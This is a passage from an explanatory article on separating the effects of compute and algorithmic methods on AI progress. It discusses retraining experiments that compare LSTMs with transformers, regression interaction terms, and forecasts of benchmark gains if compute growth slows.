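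Total compute may still have driven much of this progress. According to Epoch AI, media reports put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, even as the final training run shrank. Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If those experiments produced the new reasoning methods, compute caused part of the gain that a regression on training compute would attribute to date.

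Switching to total compute would again make it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of date. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's combined compute for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025 and found roughly steady exponential growth, at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizons. Total compute includes more of what might affect scores, but it is as closely correlated with release date as training compute used to be.

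### Retraining old and new methods at several scales

An experimenter can avoid relying on developers' choices by training old and new methods with the same compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same loss as an old one, its gain is 10. Starting from a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters, they changed one component at a time and compared the compute needed:

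- a newer activation function: 1.17-fold
- a newer way of encoding word positions: 1.44-fold
- a newer way of normalising the signals inside the network: 1.87-fold
- the AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent: 1.67-fold

Combining separate estimates of each innovation's gain can exaggerate how much methods have improved. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the separate estimates multiplied to a 3.55-fold gain, but reversing all four together made only a 1.33-fold difference.

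These small gains left most of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some innovations become more valuable with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads text one token at a time. For each design they fitted

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−k)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent k was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one with the older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. At the easier of two loss targets, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At the harder target it needed 29 times as much.

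Given these exponents, for the LSTM to match the transformer's loss, its compute must grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute.

When the value of a method depends on scale, the split between compute and methods depends on the order of the steps. The fitted curves give these losses above the minimum, with the figures for 10²² FLOP extrapolated:

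| Method | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

If developers had switched to the transformer at 10¹⁶ FLOP and then scaled it up, the switch would account for 12% of the total improvement, measured in logarithms, and compute for 88%. If they had scaled up the LSTM first and switched at 10²² FLOP, the switch would account for 37% and compute for 63%. A quarter of the improvement required both the transformer and the larger scale, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

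A regression can represent this by adding an interaction term:

score = a + b × log(compute) + d × date + e × date × log(compute)

If the regression includes an interaction between log(compute) and date, the effect of a tenfold increase in compute is b + e × date, which changes over time. The yearly gain at fixed compute is d + e × log(compute), which changes with scale. A regression without the interaction gives average effects that depend on which models are in the sample.

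Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Their total gain since the LSTM was 3,360-fold, made up of three factors:

352 (from the LSTM to an early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. They had followed advice to put most of any increase in compute into larger models, until the Chinchilla study showed that data should grow as fast as model size. The older advice becomes less efficient as compute grows, so the gain from abandoning it also depends on compute. Together, the two scale-dependent factors account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same years was only about 20-fold.

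On this account, part of the apparent progress over time is growth in compute. The transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept increasing as developers trained larger models. The latest transformers with mixture-of-experts layers seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers is twofold and does not grow from year to year.

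The extrapolation is fragile. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure is for about 65,000 times as much compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, can lower the total gain from 3,360-fold to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

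The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues measure how well models predict text, not benchmark scores, and they only cover methods up to 2023. Nearly all the models in recent regressions are transformers, so the largest scale-dependent improvement, the switch to transformers, happened before those samples begin. Old and modern transformers have almost equal scaling exponents (0.089 and 0.093), which suggests that, for the components tested, it is reasonable to use a regression without an interaction between compute and date.

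Reinforcement learning and newer training data may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues' results hint at this, since the limits on attainable MATH Level 5 scores rose mainly for models trained with high compute. However, Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in the slope on compute. The evidence for an interaction between compute and release date is therefore mixed for models released since 2023.

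### What would happen if compute growth slowed?

In the invented frontier example, the three pairs of coefficients gave the same forecast as long as compute kept growing at its usual rate. If growth in compute halves, from 0.7 to 0.35 powers of ten a year, the forecasts separate:

| Forecast | Yearly gain in log-odds | Score after two years, starting at 50% | Years from 50% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
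| Date trend alone | 1.06 | 89% | 2.8 |
| Compute 0.4, date 0.78 | 0.92 | 86% | 3.2 |
| Compute 0.8, date 0.50 | 0.78 | 83% | 3.8 |
| Compute 1.2, date 0.22 | 0.64 | 78% | 4.6 |
| Methods slow as much as compute | 0.53 | 74% | 5.6 |

The three middle rows are based on the assumption that methods keep improving at the old rate. Whitfill and colleagues question this because, in their theory, better methods come from experiments, which need compute. If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, methods eventually improve half as fast too, so the whole yearly gain halves regardless of how it was originally split between compute and methods. The last row shows this result, which is lower than all the regression forecasts.

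The result depends on treating compute as the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the theory and assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The theory also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more compute. If that happened, the forecasts would underestimate the pace of progress.

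Whitfill and colleagues applied the theory to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

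Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen these delays. Replacing the straight line with the bending curve increases the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The baseline is a separate problem, because the forecasts assume that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while Epoch AI found that their growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

A real slowdown in compute growth would test these theories far better than past data can, provided that it affected experiments as well as final training runs. The leading models' training compute grew slowly after GPT-4, but spending on research compute kept rising, so that period was not such a test. If total compute growth halved and the yearly gain in benchmark scores fell only slightly, that would show that methods can improve without much extra compute. If the gain also halved, either compute drove most past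 progress or the improvement in methods depended on it.
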